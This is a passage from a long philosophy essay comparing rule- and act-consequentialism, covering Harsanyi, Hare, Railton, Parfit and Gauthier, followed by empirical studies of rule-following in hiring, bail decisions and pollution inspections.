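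### What people would agree to

John Harsanyi and Richard Brandt gave a different reason to accept the best code, that people would choose it under fair conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Harsanyi's choosers are behind a "veil of ignorance" and don't know any specific facts about themselves. Brandt's choosers know all the relevant facts, have a normal mixture of selfish and altruistic concerns, and have roughly equal bargaining power.

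We can apply Harsanyi's version to the earlier example of a community of 1,000 people with 100 promises each. Under the permissive code, each person gained an average of 20 units but lost 50 through reduced trust. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 1,000 would therefore expect to be 30 units better off under the strict code, and would choose it. Brandt's version is less certain to favour the best code. Someone who knows she rarely relies on other people's promises might prefer the permissive one, and the result would depend on how she bargained with everyone else.

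Even if everybody would choose the strict code, nobody has agreed to it, and we don't usually think that people must keep agreements they would have made but didn't. The imaginary choosers might not keep their agreement either, because if they cared only about the total good, each would have the same reason as Ruth to break the code whenever breaking it would do more good. Harsanyi could reply that they are choosing a code for people to accept as part of their consciences, so people would feel bound by it, but that only explains why Ruth will probably keep her promise, not why she should.

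A better interpretation is that the imaginary agreement helps Ruth justify herself to other people. If the people queuing in the rain complain that she could have helped them, she can answer that they too would have chosen a code that requires people to keep such promises, because they would expect to do better under it. This seems a respectable reason to keep her word, and it doesn't require her to treat the rule as sacred.

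But that reason is not about how much good she does. Derek Parfit argued that the rules everyone could rationally will are those that would make things go best. Rajczi points out that a theory based on this argument has consequentialist rules but a non-consequentialist foundation, because it ultimately justifies following the rules by what people could rationally will. The same seems true of Brandt's and Harsanyi's arguments if we use them to show that Ruth must keep her promise. Someone who cares only about the objective can use the veil to help choose a code. To be bound by that choice in a divergence case, she must also care about being able to justify herself to others, even when doing so makes things worse.

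### Fairness to people who keep the rules

Another reason to follow the code is that breaking it may take advantage of people who follow it. Smart discusses an example from A. K. Stout in which the authorities ban watering gardens during a hot spell. A gardener expects nearly everyone to obey and knows that the little water he needs will make no difference. So he secretly waters a secluded flower bed and gives the flowers anonymously to a home for old ladies. The flowers make the old ladies happy, and nobody goes short of water.

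Many people would still say that the gardener's secret watering is unfair, because he can do it safely only if his neighbours leave their own gardens dry. Smart weighs considerations on both sides, all of them consequences. The gardener will feel uneasy about his secret and find it harder to urge others to obey, which may do enough harm to cancel out the good of the flowers. Smart adds that the gardener shouldn't water his flowers in a society of extreme utilitarians who all had an equal chance to do so in secret, because watering would be rational for all of them and the water would run out.

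Fairness explains this case better than a troubled conscience does, because the gardener's neighbours would hardly think what he had done was fairer if it didn't trouble him. Fairness also explains the case of the factory that discharges its waste because 95 others don't. But it may favour a different rule from the one in force. If there is enough spare water for five gardens out of 100, a total ban wastes that water, but a lottery would let five people grow flowers without taking advantage of anyone.

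In many divergence cases, nobody is exploiting other people's restraint. When Smart gives his friend's money to the hospital, he gains nothing, and nobody else is worse off for having kept a promise. He does rely on trust that other people built by keeping their promises, since his friend might not have believed him without it. But if this is wrong, it wrongs his friend, not everyone who keeps their word. The surgeon in Transplant also relies on trust that other surgeons have earned, because it brought the young man to the clinic. But taking his organs would be just as wrong if the surgeon had found him asleep on a park bench. When Iris bugs a suspect without a court order, she doesn't depend on other officers' restraint at all.

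Where fairness fits into the theory is also a problem. If it is part of the objective, we should already have counted the unfairness when working out which act would do more good. The gardener's flowers might then not be worth the unfairness, but if they were, the rule and the objective would diverge again and we would have no further reason to follow the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that a theory that merely lists fairness as a good doesn't explain what fairness is or why it matters.

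The entry's alternative is that fairness consists in conforming to practices that we can justify by their results. This explains why breaking the rule would be unfair, but "unfair" then means little more than "forbidden by the best practices", and Ruth already knew that the best practices forbid it. If fairness is instead an independent reason that can outweigh the total good, it may well give the gardener a reason to obey the ban. But someone who accepts rules only because they serve the objective can't appeal to that reason without acquiring a second basic concern.

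### Suikkanen's hybrid theory

Suikkanen tries to give people a reason to follow the code without adding a concern unrelated to well-being. His theory uses two kinds of value. *Agent-neutral* value is the same from everybody's point of view, like the well-being the code promotes. *Agent-relative* value depends on whose act we are considering. It includes all agent-neutral value, plus the value for an agent of doing something that expresses a virtue. If Ruth keeps her promise because the code requires it, that makes the outcome better relative to her but not relative to anyone else.

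The extra value isn't simply a reward for obeying rules. Suikkanen borrows two tests for a virtue from Hooker. First, the trait must be good for people generally in favourable circumstances, where other people are virtuous too. The traits that pass this test are the dispositions people acquire by accepting the best code. Second, the trait must be desirable for the agent and those around her in their actual circumstances. Trustworthiness passes both tests, since people like and rely on trustworthy neighbours even in an imperfect town.

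In Dietz's example, everyone's accepting a rule that required jumping jacks at noon would have wonderful results, so a disposition to do them might pass the first test. But where most people don't accept the rule and a jumping jack only does harm, the disposition fails the second test, so doing a jumping jack has no extra value.

Suikkanen uses the two kinds of value to answer the charge of incoherence. An impartial observer, who has no personal ties and never acts, has reasons that depend only on agent-neutral value. We choose the best code by asking what this observer would prefer. Ruth does act, so her own reasons depend on agent-relative value. The two accounts don't contradict each other because they concern different people's reasons. According to the hybrid theory, an act is right if no alternative would produce more agent-relative value.

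Suikkanen gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the parent who promised to take two children to the park could produce 2 more units of well-being by taking the neighbours' three instead, and that acting from trustworthiness is worth 5 units relative to the parent. Keeping the promise is then better by 3 units, so under the theory, the parent should follow the rule. In the fishing village, suppose one household could produce 40 more units of well-being by using its trawler instead of its small nets, and that showing restraint is also worth 5 units relative to the household. Using the trawler is then better by 35 units, so under the theory, the household should break the rule.

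These results depend on the weight we give to virtue. The parent should break the promise too if acting virtuously is worth only 1 unit, and the household should keep its small nets if it is worth 50. Suikkanen admits that he leaves the weights open, and that the theory would become act-consequentialism if they were small enough and rule-consequentialism if they were large enough. He replies that Hooker's theory also leaves some weights open, such as how much priority to give the worse off, and that we can use our convictions about cases to settle them.

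This reply is fair, but it makes the theory's success with familiar cases less impressive. To get the usual verdicts, refusing to kill must be worth more than a net four lives in Transplant, while doing only one's fair share must be worth less than nine lives in the lifejacket case. These weights are consistent because they apply to different virtues. But if we choose each weight because it gives the verdict we already accept, we can't learn much from the theory about a new case until we have decided what we think of it.

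The theory may also have surprising implications for an agent's own future. Suppose Ruth could ensure that she keeps five similar promises next week by breaking one today. If each virtuous act is worth 5 units relative to her, she seems to have more reason to break today's promise than to keep it. Suikkanen could say that her present acts matter more to her now than her later ones, but he would then need to explain why.

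The hybrid theory gives Ruth a better answer to Smart than "because it's the rule". She can say that the total good matters to what she should do, but so does being someone Paul can trust. A person who accepts rules only for the sake of the objective can't give this answer, because she has the same reasons as the impartial observer, who would prefer Ruth to go to the food bank.

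## Using rules to decide while judging acts by their results

Someone who cares only about the objective can admit that Ruth acts wrongly in clearing the garage, because the food bank needs her slightly more than Paul does, and still want her to be the kind of person who turns up on Saturday. An earlier revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this position *partial* rule-consequentialism. Its supporters use rules only to make decisions, whereas *full* rule-consequentialists also use them to judge acts and to decide when blame, guilt and praise are appropriate. The partial version avoids the incoherence objection because its supporters never call an act right when another would have done more good.

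### Hare's two levels

The British philosopher R. M. Hare developed one of the best-known forms of this position. He distinguished an *intuitive* level of moral thinking, where we follow simple principles such as "keep your promises" without working out the consequences, from a *critical* level, where we work out what would be best for everyone. To show the difference, Hare imagined two extreme characters, the archangel and the prole. The archangel has superhuman knowledge, thinks instantly and has no biases, so he can reason critically about everything and needs no principles. The prole can't reason critically at all, so he needs principles that are easy to learn and remember. Each of us resembles both to some extent, and at different times.

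We need critical thinking to choose our everyday principles. Hare thought we should also use it when two principles conflict, or when a case is so unusual that we doubt whether the principles suit it.

These conditions are harder to apply than they look. Ruth's principle about promises conflicts with a principle about helping people in need. If every such conflict called for critical thinking, she would go back to weighing consequences in most divergence cases, because the rule usually stops her from doing some good. Hare's theory therefore seems to need principles of different strengths, so that a promise plainly outweighs a routine request for help. An unreliable police officer like Dana would probably treat too many of her cases as unusual. A signal she could recognise without estimating consequences, such as a threat to someone's life, would better protect her from this mistake. Hare's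 advice would then be close to Hooker's rule about preventing disasters.

Deciding when to deliberate can also take deliberation. Railton (1984) points out in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* that someone who tries to work out how long to spend on a decision must first work out how long to spend on that, and so on without end. We avoid this in practice because we habitually give more time to decisions that look important or hard to predict.

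### Good characters that lead to wrong acts

So far, the rules have helped people who were unsure what would be best. Railton argues that it can also be good to have a character that leads you to knowingly do less good than you could. His *sophisticated consequentialist* is committed to living the life that does the most good but isn't especially attached to any way of making decisions. He is like a tennis player who used to play badly because he was obsessed with winning. A coach advised him to concentrate on the game itself, and he came to love it for its own sake and won more often. The player didn't have to hide his wish to win from himself, and he would have given up the new approach if it had made him play worse.

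Juan and Linda have a commuting marriage and usually see each other every other week. One week Linda seems depressed and harried, so Juan plans an extra trip to see her. He could instead send the fare to OXFAM to help pay for a well in a drought-stricken village. We can suppose that this would do more good, even after allowing for Linda's unhappiness, Juan's guilt and any harm to their marriage. Juan knows this and could write the cheque if he tried, but he goes to see Linda.

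Railton says Juan acts wrongly. But Juan would have written the cheque only if he had been less devoted to Linda, and he might then have become more cynical and self-centred and done less good over his life. So he may have the character he ought to have, even though it leads him to the wrong choice. If we feel he was right to go, we may really be reacting to the kind of person who would have stayed at home, who might be too distant or righteous to appeal to us.

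Adams (1976), in *Motive Utilitarianism*, gives an example with much lower stakes. Jack is visiting the cathedral at Chartres for the first time and is so excited that he wants to see everything. He had planned to leave at lunchtime but stays all day, so he will miss dinner, have trouble finding a bed, and drive for hours in the dark, which he hates. Late in the day he is studying the sculpture on the choir screen but not enjoying it very much. He knows he would be happier on balance if he left, but he stays.

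Staying is wrong by act-utilitarian standards. Yet if Jack had cared more about maximising happiness than about seeing the whole cathedral, he would probably have enjoyed the visit much less. His enthusiasm may therefore do more good than harm. This doesn't justify his looking at the choir screen, because looking at it doesn't cause his enjoyment of the rest of the cathedral. His enthusiasm causes both. *Motive utilitarianism* holds that one pattern of motives is morally better than another to the extent that it is more useful, and by that standard Jack's motives are good.

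In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes Clare, who can either benefit her child or give much greater benefits to a stranger. She benefits her child because she loves him. As a consequentialist, she believes she is acting wrongly, but she also believes it would be wrong to make herself stop loving him, because parents' love does so much good. She therefore thinks she has no reason to feel remorse or to resolve to act differently next time. Parfit calls this *blameless wrongdoing*, in which "it is the act and not the agent that is immoral."

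### What the best disposition costs

The same thing happens in all three cases, as an invented example about promises shows. Suppose a woman who firmly keeps her promises gains 1,000 units of good from cooperation over her life, but loses 10 in each of five cases where breaking a promise would have done more good. If she decided case by case, she would avoid those five losses but lose 300 units because people would trust her less and she would sometimes make mistakes.

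| Disposition | Gain from full cooperation | Lost in the five divergence cases | Lost through distrust and mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm promise-keeper | 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 950 |
| Case-by-case calculator | 1,000 | 0 | 300 | 700 |
| Perfect exception-maker | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Nobody can acquire the third disposition. The promise-keeper could break any one of the five promises, just as Juan could write the cheque, but she can't become someone who would reliably break only those five while everyone trusted her as much as before. Parfit makes the same point about Clare. We can imagine a mother's love that would "switch off" whenever several strangers' lives were at stake, but people can't adjust their feelings so precisely.

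Firmness is the better of the dispositions she could actually have, by 250 units. An act-consequentialist can therefore hope she will be a firm promise-keeper and still judge that she acts wrongly five times. This assumes that breaking one promise would not change her character. If one breach turned her into a calculator, it would gain 10 units but might lose much of the 250, so keeping that promise would probably be right.

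The result also depends on how often the rule does worse, and by how much. She would do better as a calculator if she had more than 30 divergence cases with 10 units at stake in each. She would also do better as a calculator if she lost 400 units instead of 10 in one of the five cases, because firmness would then bring her only 560. But a third disposition, keeping her promises except in emergencies, might be better still. If it made her lose 20 units in trust, she would end up with 940. Hare's two levels and Hooker's rule about disasters both allow for such exceptions.

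Adams uses two women, Martha and Mary, to show that having good motives is worth more than intending to have them. Martha wants only to maximise the good. She realises that she would do more good if she cared strongly about other things, and she tries hard to but never succeeds. Mary has always cared about other things. Martha has acted rightly as often as she could, but Mary's motives have done more good. A motive utilitarian therefore has some reason to say that Martha has lived less well, though not because of any of her acts.

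One might object that no theory should make it impossible to avoid acting wrongly. The promise-keeper acts wrongly in the five divergence cases, but making herself a calculator to avoid this would also be wrong. Parfit replies that we find it hard to believe that somebody could be unable to avoid deserving blame, rather than unable to avoid acting wrongly. Clare can avoid deserving blame, since nobody should blame her for what she does out of love for her child. This seems a good answer if "wrong" means only that something else would have been better, but it is less satisfying if we expect a person who has done wrong to have something to regret.

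### Whether a good disposition justifies the act

The philosopher David Gauthier defended a more generous view of acts like these. He argued that if it is rational for people pursuing their own interests to be disposed to keep agreements, it is also rational for them to keep those agreements, even when breaking one would benefit them more. People who can't hide their intentions do better if they are trustworthy, because others would otherwise exclude them from useful agreements. If we read the numbers in the table as the woman's own benefits, Gauthier would say it is rational for her both to be a firm promise-keeper and to keep all five promises.

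A similar argument about morality would be very useful to rule-consequentialists. If having the best disposition made it right to act on that disposition, Ruth would be right to clear the garage, and rule-consequentialists could say so while still aiming to do the most good.

Parfit rejects arguments of this kind. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily crazy, so that no threat can influence him and the robber can only flee. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational.

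In another example, two people share a desert island. One of them always carries out his threats, and he has enslaved the other by threatening to blow up the island. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats and believes it is rational to do so. Since neither can deceive the other, a threat would now be useless. But the first man forgets this and threatens to blow up the island unless he is given a coconut. The former slave refuses, and they both die. Parfit thinks it was rational for the former slave to acquire this disposition but irrational to refuse to hand over the coconut, since he knew that refusing would be disastrous for him and better for nobody.

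A defender of Gauthier could reply that the disposition was no longer worth having when the man asked for the coconut. Parfit therefore describes a moral case in which the disposition remains worth having. A criminal threatens to kill your children unless he can film you doing something obscene. He will later use the film to blackmail you into helping with minor crimes, and you know you will give in to save your career. You could escape his power by giving up your career, but then he would kill your children. So you ought to keep your career and let him make the film, even though this leaves you open to blackmail. But it is wrong to help with the crimes, because if you refuse, he will only ruin your career.

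These examples seem to refute the general principle that an act is justified whenever it comes from a disposition we ought to have. They don't show that the promise-keeper is wrong to keep her five promises, and Parfit allows that there may be some other reason to keep a costly promise. A defender of Gauthier might point out that the blackmailer wants you to be corruptible for perverse reasons, whereas people value a promise-keeper because of what she will do for them. But a man who always carries out his threats benefits from his disposition in much the same way, since people give in to him because of what he will do. So the promise-keeper's 250 extra units are a good reason to have her disposition, but they don't show that she was right to act on it.

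### Holding a rule firmly while knowing what it is for

If Ruth believes her rule about promises is only a tool, she may stop following it when it seems not to work. David McNaughton raised this objection to Hare. Someone who thinks lying is wrong in itself will probably feel guiltier about a lie than someone who thinks she has only broken a useful guideline. McNaughton also doubted that anyone could keep the two kinds of thinking apart, reasoning like a utilitarian while acting like someone who isn't one. Hare replied that he did his own moral thinking this way, so it must be possible. That answers the claim that nobody can do it, but his report about himself is weak evidence that most people can.

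Railton replies more fully that we can care about something for its own sake even if we would stop caring under certain conditions. In his example, Juan loves Linda and usually acts for her sake, without thinking about the good that marriages do. But he would try to live differently if he came to believe his life was morally indefensible. Most commitments are conditional, and people still keep them when giving them up would bring a small advantage.

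Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, object that this misplaces the problem, because relationships differ in the conditions that govern them as well as in people's motives. Juan's commitment to Linda still depends on the overall good, even if he never thinks about it when he is with her. Railton had anticipated a similar objection and replied that critics must show that such a condition would destroy the relationship.

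The objection seems stronger for love than for promises. Linda might well be hurt to learn what Juan's devotion depends on, but Paul mainly needs to know that Ruth will turn up. If she is as reliable as someone who thinks promises are sacred, he has little to complain about. Suppose, though, that knowing the purpose of her rule makes the promise-keeper a little less firm, so that she ends up with 850 units instead of the 950 she would have had if she believed that breaking a promise was wrong in itself. That is still much better than the calculator's 700, but by her own standards she would have a reason to stop believing her theory.

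### Hiding the objective from people who follow the rules

Parfit calls a theory *self-effacing* if, by its own standards, its supporters ought to make themselves believe a different one. A theory might also be *esoteric*, meaning that a few people should go on believing it while hiding it from everyone else. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick accepted that secrecy about morality might sometimes be for the best. Bernard Williams called this "Government House" consequentialism because, like colonial rulers, a few people would know what the rules were for and when to break them, while everyone else would have to obey.

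Hare's version doesn't need an elite of this kind, since everyone can sometimes think critically. But one might still arise. The legislature might best serve the objective by telling Dana that officers must never bug a suspect without a court order, while telling Iris, whose judgement is more reliable, that they sometimes may. It would then be deceiving Dana.

Parfit agrees that we can't welcome this conclusion but denies that this makes the theory false. He also argues that it would be dangerous for everybody to forget why they held their rules. Circumstances change, and a morality that once worked well might one day make a nuclear war more likely. If nobody remembered that people had chosen these beliefs for their good effects, nobody would think to revise them. So at least a few people should keep evidence of that choice, though they needn't have any special status and would do nothing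 unless the rules became disastrous.

Some philosophers hold that a moral theory must meet a *publicity condition*, which roughly requires that people could always recognise the theory as true and teach it openly without violating it. Railton objects that this begs the question, because it exempts the act of teaching a theory from being judged by its consequences. If a demon punished humanity for using any moral reasoning except Kant's, consequentialists should try to convert everyone to Kant's ethics, but their own theory could still be true. Parfit thinks a theory that nobody should believe might be true if morality is something we discover, but not if it is a social product that people must be able to acknowledge to one another.

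Rule-consequentialists are in a better position here. Hooker selects a code for everyone to accept, which fits the idea that moral rules should be public. Parfit similarly notes that a theory can't be esoteric if it selects the beliefs that would be best for all of us to hold. In practice, an act-consequentialist will seldom have good reason to hide the objective either, because secrets get out and people who discover the deception may stop trusting the rules altogether. But she objects to deceiving Dana because it probably wouldn't work, and many of us think Dana is entitled to a better reason than that.

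### Blaming people for doing as they were advised

Judging acts by their results also makes it hard to say when people deserve blame. Hooker imagines that your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. The decision procedure that act-consequentialists recommend includes a rule against lying, and no disaster threatens, so you admit that you did. This annoys your boss and causes tension between you. Nobody else saw you leave, so a lie would have been safe and would have done more good. By act-consequentialist standards, telling the truth was therefore wrong, even though you followed the recommended procedure.

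Whether anyone should blame you is a separate question. Shelly Kagan, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith have defended *global consequentialism*, the view that we should assess everything directly by its consequences, including acts, rules, motives and decision procedures. On this view, we should blame people only when blaming them does the most good. Suppose that lying would have done 5 units more good than telling the truth, and that blaming you for your honesty would do 3 units of good by calming your boss. You should still have followed the rule against lying, but you acted wrongly in telling the truth, and your colleagues should blame you for it. If telling the truth had done the most good but blaming you would still have calmed your boss, your colleagues should blame you even though you acted rightly.

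Hooker grants that these judgements are consistent but finds them extremely counterintuitive. He thinks an act is blameworthy only if it is wrong, and that a wrong act is blameworthy unless the agent has an excuse. Act-consequentialists could accept this connection and stop judging blame by its effects. But unless they counted following the right decision procedure as an excuse, they would still blame you for telling the truth.

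That may not be a serious drawback. We often excuse people who did their best with a good method, such as a doctor whose standard treatment happens to harm a patient. It is odder to excuse someone who knew that the act would do worse, as you may have when you answered your boss. Parfit's account of Clare helps explain how we could: she doesn't deserve blame because she acted on motives that it would be wrong for her to lose. An act-consequentialist could say that people deserve blame only for bad motives, and judge expressing blame by its results, like any other act. Your colleagues might then do some good by scolding you even though you didn't deserve it. This view seems much closer to what we ordinarily think, though it gives up the idea that we should judge blame only by its consequences.

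Rule-consequentialists avoid the difficulty in your boss's office, because telling the truth followed the best code and so was right. But they face a different difficulty when someone like Iris breaks the surveillance rule and saves a life in a case the code's exceptions don't cover. They must say that she acted wrongly, and usually that she deserves some blame.

### Different advice or a different use of "wrong"

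Act-consequentialism and rule-consequentialism can lead to quite different conduct, partly because act-consequentialists choose a disposition for each person separately. In the comments on *Objections to Rule Consequentialism*, its author accepts that this allows more exceptions, and more variation between people, than rule-consequentialism does, so one person might follow a looser rule than another.

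Charitable giving is another example. Parfit compares act-consequentialism with *collective consequentialism*, on which people should do what it would be best for everyone to do. Most rich people give very little, so a rich act-consequentialist may have to give away almost all her income. She may even have to weaken her personal ties to devote herself to doing good, although the results would be worse if everybody did this. Under collective consequentialism, she might have to give only a half or a quarter of her income, because that would be enough if all rich people gave their share. Hooker's limit on lifetime sacrifice similarly reduces how much she must give.

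A reader of *Objections to Rule Consequentialism* imagines an artificial intelligence that has no benefits and might end the world. The chance that it does so is 2 per cent if you build it and 30 per cent if someone else builds it first. The best rule for society would be that nobody should build it. But if someone else is certain to build it, you would reduce the danger by 28 percentage points by building it first. Railton rejects rule-consequentialism because of cases like this, in which following the best rules would be devastating since other people don't accept them. Hooker's rule about disasters might well permit you to build it, so the example counts mainly against cruder codes. The act-consequentialist's advice to build it is also risky, since every developer may believe that it is the careful one.

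In many other cases, the theories recommend the same conduct. Suppose Ruth can't reliably tell which promises to break, and she keeps her promise to Paul out of habit. Both theories favour her having the habit, and supporters of both can agree that the food bank would have gained more than Paul did and that she has nothing to be ashamed of. If they still disagree about whether she acted wrongly, they may only be using "wrong" differently. An act-consequentialist calls an act wrong if something better was available, while a rule-consequentialist calls it wrong if it breaks a rule people ought to have in their consciences.

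Adams shows how small this gap can become. Someone who accepts both act and motive utilitarianism will conclude that "there is a time to be moral, and a time to be amoral", since Jack shouldn't worry about the choir screen. But it is odd to call something a moral duty if people are better off not taking it seriously. Adams therefore prefers *conscience utilitarianism*, the view that we have a duty to do only what the most useful kind of conscience would demand of us. Such a conscience would probably object to some lies and thefts that do slightly more good than harm. If so, conscience utilitarianism will have roughly the same practical results as rule-utilitarianism.

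Railton considers this redefinition and rejects it because he thinks an act can come from the best possible conscience and still be wrong. He and Adams could agree about everything Jack should do and feel at Chartres. They would disagree in practice only if Jack asked during the visit whether he ought to leave. Railton would have to say yes, although a man who took that advice to heart might have enjoyed the cathedral less. Ruth's question on Friday night is harder because she is ready to act on the answer, and the two theories give her different answers.

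## Testing whether rule-followers do worse in practice

Hare, Railton and Hooker disagree about what makes an act right, but all assume that ordinary people would do less good if they calculated in every case. The numbers used so far to support that assumption were invented, including the 95 ordinary cases in which Dana wrongly broke the surveillance rule. Researchers have measured how well real people do when they follow rules or depart from them, mostly at work, and the results don't all favour the rules.

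### Following a rule that serves no purpose

Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, tested whether people will follow a rule that does no good. Participants moved a circle across a computer screen to a red traffic light and then on to a finishing line. They started with 20 money units, worth one dollar in total, and lost one every second. The researchers told them that they would earn the most by moving as fast as possible, but that the rule was to wait for the green light, which took 12 seconds to appear. Each person acted alone and anonymously. Breaking the rule hurt nobody and carried no penalty, while anyone who waited gave up more than half the money.

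About two-thirds of the 7,732 people who did this task waited. The share was 70 per cent among those who went straight to the task and 58 per cent among those who first answered questions about what each choice would earn them. In an abstract version, with a grey waiting area and a cross instead of a traffic light, 60 per cent waited, so people weren't just stopping at red out of habit.

Each person who waited did worse in the single case, and nobody gained except the researchers, who kept the money. The same willingness to follow rules may still do a lot of good when the rules serve a purpose. People will apparently follow a rule without knowing what it is for, which should make good rules easier to teach, but they will probably also keep following a rule after it has stopped being useful.

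The researchers asked other participants what they would do if various shares of people followed the rule, or disapproved of breaking it. About 23 per cent would wait in every case, and about 30 per cent would wait only if enough other people followed the rule or disapproved of breaking it. The 23 per cent come closest to what rule-consequentialists mean by accepting a rule, though they had learned this rule minutes earlier and may just have been trying to please the experimenters.

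In a later series, breaking the rule cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross, and compliance was 61 per cent, compared with 55 per cent without the donation. A 10 per cent chance of losing all their money for breaking the rule made almost no difference to people's compliance. A 90 per cent chance raised compliance to 78 per cent, so more than a fifth still broke the rule even though they could expect to earn more by following it. That is well short of the 90 per cent acceptance that Hooker assumes, but the participants had not been taught this rule since childhood.

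People were also more likely to break the rule when they saw others break it. On a second attempt, 77 per cent of people waited when alone. When they could see several other people's circles and one of them jumped the light, the share who waited was about 8 percentage points lower. When they saw six people all jump it, 55 per cent still waited. *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) also found that seeing violations leads to more of them.

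The condition for when exceptions are worthwhile leaves out this effect. Suppose Iris bugs a suspect for a good reason and gains 10 units of good. If just one colleague hears about it and then breaks the rule without a good reason, losing 10 units, the net gain is zero. Nobody has shown that police officers copy one another as readily as the participants who moved circles across a screen, but even a much weaker effect could matter in a large force.

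Most of these participants were American online workers, and the task mainly required patience. Gächter and his co-authors warn that the effects may be larger or smaller for other rules.

### Overriding a good prediction

When a rule has a purpose, a person who departs from it may know something the rule leaves out. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, looked for signs of this in 15 firms that filled low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Turnover was a serious problem for these firms, which paid new workers through several weeks of training. Half of those who left did so within 99 days.

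The firms introduced an online test that graded applicants green, yellow or red, based on the answers that had best predicted how earlier workers performed. Because different locations adopted the test at different times, the economists could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed about 25 per cent longer. But managers could still hire anyone, and they often chose a yellow or red applicant over a green one.

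If managers overruled the test only when they had spotted something it had missed, the managers who made the most exceptions should have ended up with the best workers. Hoffman and his co-authors found the opposite among 445 managers and about 91,000 hires. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people whose stays were 6 to 7 per cent shorter. The test also helped less where managers often overruled it. It lengthened stays by about 26 per cent at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9 per cent at locations with a rate one standard deviation above the average.

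This was not an experiment. The economists couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been yellow applicants hired after every green one had turned the job down. But the pattern was the same where there were at least as many green applicants as vacancies. The economists also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Among these, green applicants stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red ones hired ahead of them. They stayed only 4 per cent longer than the yellow ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

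The economists had figures for output per hour for about a quarter of the workers, and they found no sign that managers who made more exceptions were giving up some loyalty to get more productive people. But loyalty and output both concern what was good for the firm. A manager who took a chance on a red applicant because the applicant badly needed the job may have done some good that neither measure captures.

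The study tests whether people do worse over all their choices, the second of the three meanings of "doing worse". It compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made fewer, but it doesn't compare any manager with a strict rule.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, made the comparison with a strict rule for bail judges in a large American city. A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The law there allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. A formula added up points for facts such as the defendant's age and previous convictions, then recommended release or detention. The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020, and the judges overrode the recommendation in 18 per cent of cases.

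A judge might override the formula because she wants to release fewer people, not because she disagrees about who is risky. To separate these motives, the economists compared each judge with the formula releasing the same share of defendants. Suppose a judge and the formula would each release 80 of the same 100 people, but she jails ten people the formula would release and releases ten it would jail. If 12 of the formula's 80 would commit misconduct, its rate is 15 per cent. If two of the ten she jails are among those 12, and four of the ten she releases would commit misconduct, her total is 14 of 80, or 17.5 per cent.

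Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The economists could therefore use the misconduct rates of defendants whose judges released nearly everybody to estimate what would have happened if the other judges had done the same.

An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the formula. Misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the formula, an increase of about 15 per cent. Roughly 69 per cent of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, though this estimate has a wide margin of error.

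Comparing misconduct rates only among released defendants makes the judges look worse than they were. If the city had released everyone, that rate would have been 14.7 per cent instead of 15.9, but misconduct among all defendants would have risen from about 13 in every 100 to nearly 15, because the judges released only 83 per cent of them.

The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the formula. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have made better use of information that the formula ignored. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting bail, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had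 been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

Dana and Iris both have real counterparts, but it is hard to tell which judges resemble which. Years of experience didn't predict who would do well, though former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. The economists could estimate how many judges beat the formula, but their figures for individual judges were usually too imprecise to show which ones did. A court that kept records for long enough might be able to tell, because performance persisted. On average, a judge who seemed to do one point worse than the formula in the first half of the period did about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

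Like the hiring study, this one tests whether people do worse over all their choices. It also adds up the results for the whole court, and by that measure a strict rule would have been better, even though it would have made the best judges' decisions worse. This is a real example of Alexander's gap. The comparison isn't enough to decide whether the city should have adopted the strict rule, because it counts only misconduct at a fixed release rate. It doesn't measure what jail does to the people held there, or whether the public would accept bail decisions made by a formula.

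### Binding people to a bad rule

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with an environmental regulator in India that normally chose which industrial plants to inspect. For a random group of plants, the researchers doubled the inspection rate but required the regulator to assign the extra visits by lottery. According to J-PAL, a research centre that evaluates policies for reducing poverty, each plant in this group was certain to be inspected in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 per cent chance of another inspection in each of the next three, which averages about three inspections a year.

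Duflo and colleagues reported that plants in the programme were more than twice as likely to be inspected, and more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, and compliance rose only slightly.

Duflo and colleagues then used the experiment to model how the regulator behaved when it could choose which plants to inspect. Half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those that the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In simulations, an inspection the regulator had chosen reduced pollution three times as much as a random one, even though the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting.

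Poor information can still be worth using. Suppose that one plant in 20 is an extreme polluter, and that inspecting it prevents 100 units of pollution, while inspecting any other plant prevents 2. A random inspection then prevents 6.9 units on average. If the regulator instead inspects plants it suspects are extreme polluters, and is right only one time in five, each inspection prevents 21.6 units on average, about three times as much.

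The regulator therefore did worse at choosing which plants to inspect when it had to follow the rule. But a lottery is about as crude as a rule can be, because it ignores everything the regulator knows. A rule that sent inspectors most often to the plants with the worst records might have beaten both the lottery and the regulator's own choices. A lottery might also be worth having if inspectors took bribes to stay away. The experiment is much weaker evidence against rules in general than against this particular rule.

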